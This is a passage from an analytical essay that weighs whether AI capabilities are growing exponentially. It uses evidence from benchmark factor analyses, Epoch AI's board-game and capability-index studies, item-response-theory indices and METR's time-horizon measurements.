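of the variation, about as much as in the real studies, even though no general ability exists. If every developer spent the same amount and the correlations disappeared, the first component would explain only 10%.

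Real samples of models mix very small systems with very large ones. A psychologist who gave the same tests to toddlers and adults would also find a very large common factor, mostly due to age. Leading models also learn from much the same text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. A company that hires separate teams to improve a model at coding, law and medicine will produce correlated scores whether or not one skill helps with another.

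Ilić and Gilles Gignac raised a related doubt in 2024. They found a general factor in 591 models but could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, as when a pupil gets good marks in every subject because of good teaching. Larger models scored higher on the factor, but with diminishing returns to size. Ruan and colleagues likewise found that the components rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models trained in the same way.

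Those findings support the sceptics' claim of logarithmic returns across a much wider range of tasks than chess. But the factors are calculated from percentages of correct answers, so they have the same problems as that unit. A better test of a general ability would be to improve a model at one skill and see whether unrelated skills improve too, which correlations between finished models cannot show.

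### Learning from experience in a board game

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI tested a different kind of generality, which is whether AI systems can learn an unfamiliar task by doing it repeatedly, as a new employee does. Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, because the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch used.

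The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 of 21 objectives an expert had achieved.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made fairly basic mistakes. In this game, fatigue uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. Experts take about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player choosing at random takes 3.5. The models took 2.1, which left them about half as many rounds per day as an expert. They also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. A strategy guide written by an experienced player helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

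Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch saw no sign that they had become better at learning during the test. Measured skill at the game therefore rose that year, apparently without any gain in the ability that Chollet calls intelligence.

This finding held for less than three months. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had earned a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in Epoch's tests had used the same card. Epoch has since banned the card, reasoning that benchmark results should not depend on whether a model discovers a single trick.

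Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also describes a more direct measure of learning, the difference between a model's scores after ten playthroughs and after two. For the models available in July, this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit had criticised the setup for holding models back, and Epoch accepts that it probably understates how much they can learn.

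Two sets of results from one game are not enough to establish a growth rate, but they do undermine any claim that language models cannot learn from experience. The earlier result is still a useful warning, because the models' rising scores in the first half of 2026 were a misleading measure of their ability to learn.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Games and examinations are also alike in that a computer can score them, so developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable signal of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers.

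METR found similar weaknesses in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

These results matter for an intelligence explosion because choosing what to investigate is part of AI research. If gains on tests don't carry over to that kind of judgement, even exponential growth in test scores could overstate how close machines are to improving their successors. But the rejected papers show a gap at only one moment. Showing that the gap is growing would take at least two measurements and a common scale for verifiable and open-ended work, which nobody has.

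Benjamin Todd makes the opposite case in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), arguing that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. He finds that models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety have been moving steadily closer to experts' ratings, and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the current trend continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

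Todd's examples are good evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence about the most open-ended work, because such a chart can include only tasks that someone has found a way to grade. Matching experts' ratings of existing arguments is also easier to define, and perhaps easier to do, than coming up with a good argument.

### New mathematics

The strongest evidence that the gains are not confined to tests comes from problems nobody had solved. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks open since the 1970s. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859. The models could not have learned these proofs in training, so the problems had what Chollet calls a very high generalisation difficulty.

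However, the proofs don't refute Kapoor and colleagues. Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where people can check results, and mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team makes a similar distinction, saying that leading systems can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. Proving a theorem gives little evidence of the separate skill of deciding which problems are worth stating.

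A list of theorems also can't show a rate of growth. A conjecture is either open or settled, so there is no partial score to track over time, and mathematicians hear much more about successes than failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for half a century when it scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can complete. Any single number for its general intelligence would depend on how much weight each of those results received.

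## What do indices that combine many benchmarks show?

A single benchmark can track progress only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the best models. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and OpenAI declared the test saturated in *GPT-6 Astra*. A test is saturated when strong systems all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. A system far better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher.

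Hard tests can't measure differences between weak models either. GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT-1, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath.

Between these extremes, scores usually follow an S-curve. If a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, its yearly scores on one test might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Progress would appear to accelerate over the first four scores and slow down over the last four.

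### Linking tests that different models took

Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Their remedy is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Applied to whole benchmarks, it predicts a model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Apart from the slope, this is the Elo formula with the test as the opponent.

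Take two tests, both with a slope of 1, and three models:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | – |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model 3 | – | 73% |

Models 1 and 3 never took the same test, but Model 2 took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare the other two. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, Model 1's ability is also 0, because it scored 50%. Model 2 scored 88% on the easy test, which requires an ability 2 units above the difficulty, so its ability is 2. It scored only 27% on the hard test, which means its ability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model 3 scored 73% on the hard test, which means its ability is 1 unit above the difficulty, or 4.

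The three models are equally spaced, which neither test could have shown alone. On the easy test, Model 3 should score 98%, only 10 points more than Model 2, even though Model 2 scored 38 points more than Model 1.

The example depends entirely on Model 2. If it had scored 50% on the hard test by luck, that test's estimated difficulty would drop to 2 and Model 3's estimated ability to 3. A reliable index needs many models that link the tests in this way.

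### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 179 language models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every test. They then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum and includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

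On the original scale, the best models' abilities rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. Ho and colleagues estimated these abilities without using dates or compute figures, so they did not build in a steady trend.

Ho and colleagues also compared ability with training compute in three families of Llama models, each trained by a single method. Ability rose with the logarithm of compute, by an average of 0.39 units per tenfold increase. At that rate, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would add about 0.27 units a year, half of the total. They estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed constant. Both figures are rough, because each family had only four models and the gain per tenfold increase ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46. The results still support the sceptics' claim that returns to compute are logarithmic, but the ability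 scale, like Elo, is itself logarithmic.

A single number also hides differences such as the Claude models' weakness at vision. Given their overall ability, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, and worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Epoch now publishes separate scores for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. So the order of the best models depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes and how many it takes from each field. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

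### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI compared a single straight line through the record scores with two lines joined at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and by 15.5 points a year after it.

There is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but the date and size of the change are uncertain. Epoch repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamplings of the record scores, and a model with two lines outperformed a single line in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month as Epoch did, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested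 their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

The change came at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each type of model and found that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and reasoning models gained 14. Both trends are close to straight. In September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

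These results, measured on a scale very similar to Elo, are evidence against the sceptics' premise that performance has grown at most linearly. But two straight lines with different slopes are weak evidence for an explosion, which would require the pace to keep rising. A single improvement in method that raised the pace once could also have produced them.

A sudden break in slope also depends less on the choice of unit than a straight line does. Exponentiating a score or taking its logarithm can bend a line into a smooth curve but can't create or remove a break, whereas some change of unit can always straighten gradual acceleration. With only 17 record scores in the earlier analysis, it is hard to tell a break from a smooth curve, and Epoch did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth.

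### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, made that comparison. The researchers used four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index of mathematical ability, which they built from several contests and FrontierMath;
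- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks.

They fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score, *t* is time and the other letters are constants:

| Curve | Formula for *y* | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines | One for each type of model | Can jump and change with reasoning models |
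| One line or two joined lines | Chosen by a statistical criterion | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by a constant amount |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

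The researchers judged the curves by their predictions, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly. They fitted each curve to at least the earliest four or five results, predicted the later ones, then added one observation and repeated the process. They mainly compared the curves' average error over the following six months. They also tried several ways of selecting models, such as using only record-setters or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

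Three of the four measures had accelerated. On all three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The acceleration matters more for the time horizon than for the other measures because the researchers had already taken its logarithm. A straight line would have meant exponential growth in the length of tasks, so acceleration means growth faster than exponential.

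However, several of the curves that keep accelerating forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of the growth. It is still unclear whether the pace rose once or is still rising, which is the question that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single linear trend predicted it best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests progress may not have accelerated because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Another possible reason is that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

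The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML V2, which is not among the three, also tests programming, so a focus on programming doesn't fully explain which measures accelerated. The three are also not independent, since FrontierMath contributes to both the general index and the mathematical one.

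### The newest scores

Epoch AI used its September data to project a record score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in September, almost exactly on the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 174, a level the trend would not have reached until April 2027.

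This may be the start of another acceleration, but one model is weak evidence. Epoch re-estimates every score as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release. Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That 2-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Epoch also adopted a new statistical model during the year to improve its estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), which may explain some of the changes in published scores.

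### An index that grows exponentially

Another index of the same field rises exponentially. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) combines records for 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets, from translation to Atari games. The records come from Papers With Code, a website that collected published machine-learning results. The index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, which is growth of 26% to 32% a year.

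They built it much as one builds a stock market index. Whenever a system beats the record on some benchmark, they calculate the improvement as a percentage of the old record. They average the improvements made on each day, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. They then multiply this average by the number of new records and divide by the number of benchmarks that appeared in the past year. If the result for day *t* is *r*, the index is

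*I*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − 1) · (1 + *r*).

Each day's gain therefore builds on the earlier ones, like compound interest. The index can also rise without limit, even though most benchmarks have a maximum score, because new benchmarks replace saturated ones.

Because the index measures improvement in percentages, its results again depend on the units each benchmark uses. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is an improvement of 12.5%, but the same change is an improvement of 50% if the benchmark reports the error rate, which falls from 20% to 10%.

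Douglas and Verstyuk treat Elo ratings as logarithms, so chess progress is exponential in their data and has a doubling time similar to that of their index.

They also offer an explanation of how progress depends on its inputs. They assume that research output *Y* follows a formula economists often use for production,

*Y* = *A* · *K*^0.2 · *L*^0.8,

where *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is productivity. With the same number of researchers, doubling the computing power raises output by only 15%. But if computing power doubles every two years, output still doubles every ten, which is how fast papers and patents on AI have grown. This is an example of output that is sublinear in compute and exponential in time.

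The formula fits the benchmark index less well, as the index doubles about four times as fast. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has taken a growing share of the world's computing power, which their data don't capture. As a sign of this, they note that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. They also took the exponent of 0.2 from the share of income in the research industry that does not go to employees, rather than estimating it from AI results. Their work therefore shows that a power law is roughly compatible with the history of AI, but not that it fits better than a logarithm.

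### How one history can give both shapes

Suppose that researchers introduce a new test every year, each harder than the last. The best model always scores 27% on the newest test, and a year later the next model scores 73% on it. Both kinds of index can use these results:

| Year | Index from item response theory | Index from compounded percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
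| 3 | 6 | 20.1 |

If every test has a slope of 1, going from 27% to 73% always adds 2 units of ability, so the first index rises in a straight line. But 73% is 2.7 times 27%, so the second index grows 2.7-fold every year. Both indices use the same scores from the same models, but the first adds up the steps while the second multiplies them.

Douglas and Verstyuk's index technically meets Thorstad's challenge to supply an exponential metric. But a compounded index grows exponentially whenever percentage gains arrive at a steady rate, so we learn little about the machines from its exponential shape. Its doubling time is informative, and a change in the doubling time would be more so.

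Epoch's straight lines need the same caution, because the abilities and difficulties, like Elo ratings, can be exponentiated without changing any prediction. Linear progress of 0.55 units a year then becomes exponential growth of 73% a year. That percentage is also arbitrary, because it depends on giving WinoGrande a slope of 1. If Ho and colleagues had instead given a slope of 1 to a test twice as steep, every ability would double and the growth rate would be 200% a year. Playing strength in chess has a more definite growth rate, because it comes from the odds in actual games.

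Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, each 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete. If that relationship still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

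## What does growth look like when tasks are measured in human working time?

In 2024 Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible metric on which AI grows exponentially. In March 2025 METR published one, the *time horizon*, which measures tasks by how much working time a human expert needs to complete them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

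### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

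METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. They fitted the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

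Suppose an agent completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. These rates lie equally far above and below one half, so the curve crosses 50% midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That point is one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours. The slope β comes out at 0.6, and the fitted curve gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
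|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

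### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Between those dates, the longest horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

An exponential fitted these results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A straight line from GPT-2 to o3 would put GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at more than an hour, but METR estimated it at about five minutes.

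In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 remained about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

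| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

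Later models improved faster than even well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test was nearly saturated.

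Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires a sufficient number of tasks that the model usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR therefore warned, when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

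In November, METR replaced the test with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one working week on the new tasks, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the original paper's rate. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the new rate, they would reach it around mid-2027.

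### How accurate are the human times?

For version 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all the tasks lacked usable timings.

Many possible errors would change the horizons without changing their growth rate. If every task took people half as long as METR believes, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor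 of 2.3.

Whose working time is measured matters even more. Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Measured against experienced staff, every horizon might be 5 to 18 times shorter. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that would delay any given milestone by only 8 to 15 months.

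An error that grows with task length is more serious because it would change the growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours ten months later. If the week-long tasks were listed at three times their true length and the shorter tasks were listed correctly, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 13 hours. Horizons would then have doubled every seven or eight months over that period, close to the rate in the original paper.

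The error could also make progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose quick work would make those tasks look too short. Researchers could settle this by timing more people on long tasks, but each attempt costs days or weeks of an expert's pay. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times from how well AI models perform. This could fill gaps in the records cheaply, but it can't independently check whether human time tracks difficulty for AI.

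### Would other tasks give the same growth?

METR's revision shows how much the growth rate depends on the tasks. With the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulties.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's tasks for models from the same period. Both trends were exponential, but they implied annual growth of about 37-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 6-fold on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates of how long the easier repairs take people were too low, which would exaggerate growth on SWE-bench Verified.

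METR later found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single figure such as "one working week" applies to little besides well-specified software work. Thorstad asked about intelligence in general, so the similar trends matter more here than the different lengths, but METR has far less data outside software.

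The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. In later work, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass code that is unfit for use.

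Recent evidence from real work shows much shorter time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents data on how the company's researchers use agents. The agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat less than three hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

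The gap is wider at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses Epoch AI's capability index to estimate the 80% horizons METR would have found for OpenAI's and Google's models. Naam reports that these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available in September, Naam's method gives 26.7 hours, whereas OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes.

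A lower level alone wouldn't count against exponential growth, but Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, METR's tests will have measured progress on a kind of task that matters less and less. However, four months at one company is a short record. Researchers also probably give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, which can keep the success rate on delegated tasks flat. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids both problems, but it is less like real work.

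### Are hours a good measure of difficulty?

Unlike chess ratings, hours have a true zero and a price, but a task that takes longer is not always harder. Copying out a telephone directory takes days and requires no skill. METR excludes such cases by requiring tasks that nobody can easily split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals a new fault might count as a long task.

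Even for such tasks, a two-day task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a one-day task. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from one day to two is as large a step as going from one minute to two.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results more accurately than METR's did.

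The flat stretch probably made progress between 2023 and early 2025 look faster than it was, because the best horizons rose from about 4 minutes to an hour in that time. It can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to a working week. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

Long tasks raise a further problem, which is that people fail at them too. One could define the horizon as the length at which an AI system and a human expert are equally likely to succeed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong discussion, concerns what happens to such a measure as the AI's success rate comes to fall with length no faster than the human one. Suppose experts succeed half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, with a slope β of 0.4, and an AI system has a 50% horizon of three hours throughout:

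| Slope β of the AI system | Length at which it and the experts are equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 hours |
| 0.5 | 48 hours |
| 0.42 | About 3 million hours |
| 0.4 | None: the AI system is ahead at every length |

METR's horizon would show no progress from the first row to the last, while the alternative measure goes to infinity. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the human slope. But the fitted slopes are noisy, and tiny changes in them change the alternative measure enormously, so an infinite value is very weak evidence of an explosion.

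### What is growing exponentially?

The philosophical difficulty from chess returns here in a milder form. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that METR's horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on the tasks. A small example shows why. Suppose a test has five tasks, each four times as long as the one before, and each year's best model completes one more of them:

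| Year | Longest task completed | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 20% |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 40% |
| 3 | 16 minutes | 60% |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 80% |
| 5 | 256 minutes | 100% |

For the same models, the length of the longest task grows exponentially while the score grows linearly. Lewis adds that if capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than everything before it. On METR's figures, Opus 4.6 added almost seven hours to a previous total of about five, but few people who used both models would say it advanced that much.

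METR's formula leads to the same conclusion, because the logarithm of a task's length works like an opponent's Elo rating. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 1.8, which is equivalent to gaining about 100 Elo points. A sceptic can therefore say that skill has risen linearly, and that each equal gain in skill has added more hours to the horizon than the last.

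The hours are still more informative than playing strengths in chess because they come from timing people at work. Steady gains in Elo points did not have to correspond to a steady doubling of human time. If each additional hour had made tasks harder by the same amount, the same steady gains in skill would have lengthened the tasks machines could complete by a fixed number of hours a year.

So METR meets Thorstad's challenge for one broad class of tasks, and does so better than any index built only from test scores. The growth has been at least exponential, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves suggests that it was faster. This also undermines the claim that returns are logarithmic. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If compute alone had produced the gains, horizons growing 3.4-fold a year would be proportional to compute raised to the power 0.76, and horizons growing tenfold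 a year to compute raised to the power 1.4. Better methods contributed too, so neither exponent measures the return to compute by itself. But a sceptic who claims that exponential inputs have produced only linear progress has to argue that human working time is the wrong unit.

It is reasonable to argue that capability gains are sublinear, because doubling an agent's time horizon need not double its usefulness. Suppose a programmer hands an agent a 16-hour project in one-hour pieces and spends 10 minutes checking each, or 160 minutes in total. An agent with twice the horizon can take two-hour pieces, but each piece contains twice as much code and may fail in more complicated ways. If each check now takes 18 minutes, the total is 144 minutes, only 10% less.

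## Can growth be measured by the computing power and money saved?

All the measures so far require a judgement about how much better one system is than another. Researchers can avoid that judgement by fixing a level of performance, such as a particular test score, and tracking the compute needed to reach it. If the best method needed 100 units of compute last year and needs 50 now, *algorithmic efficiency* has doubled.

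As with the old and new versions of Stockfish, this measure avoids the dispute over units because it counts arithmetic operations, which have a true zero. But researchers still have to choose which level of performance to fix, and that choice matters a great deal.

### How quickly the compute requirement has fallen

The idea predates language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace surveyed fields such as chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

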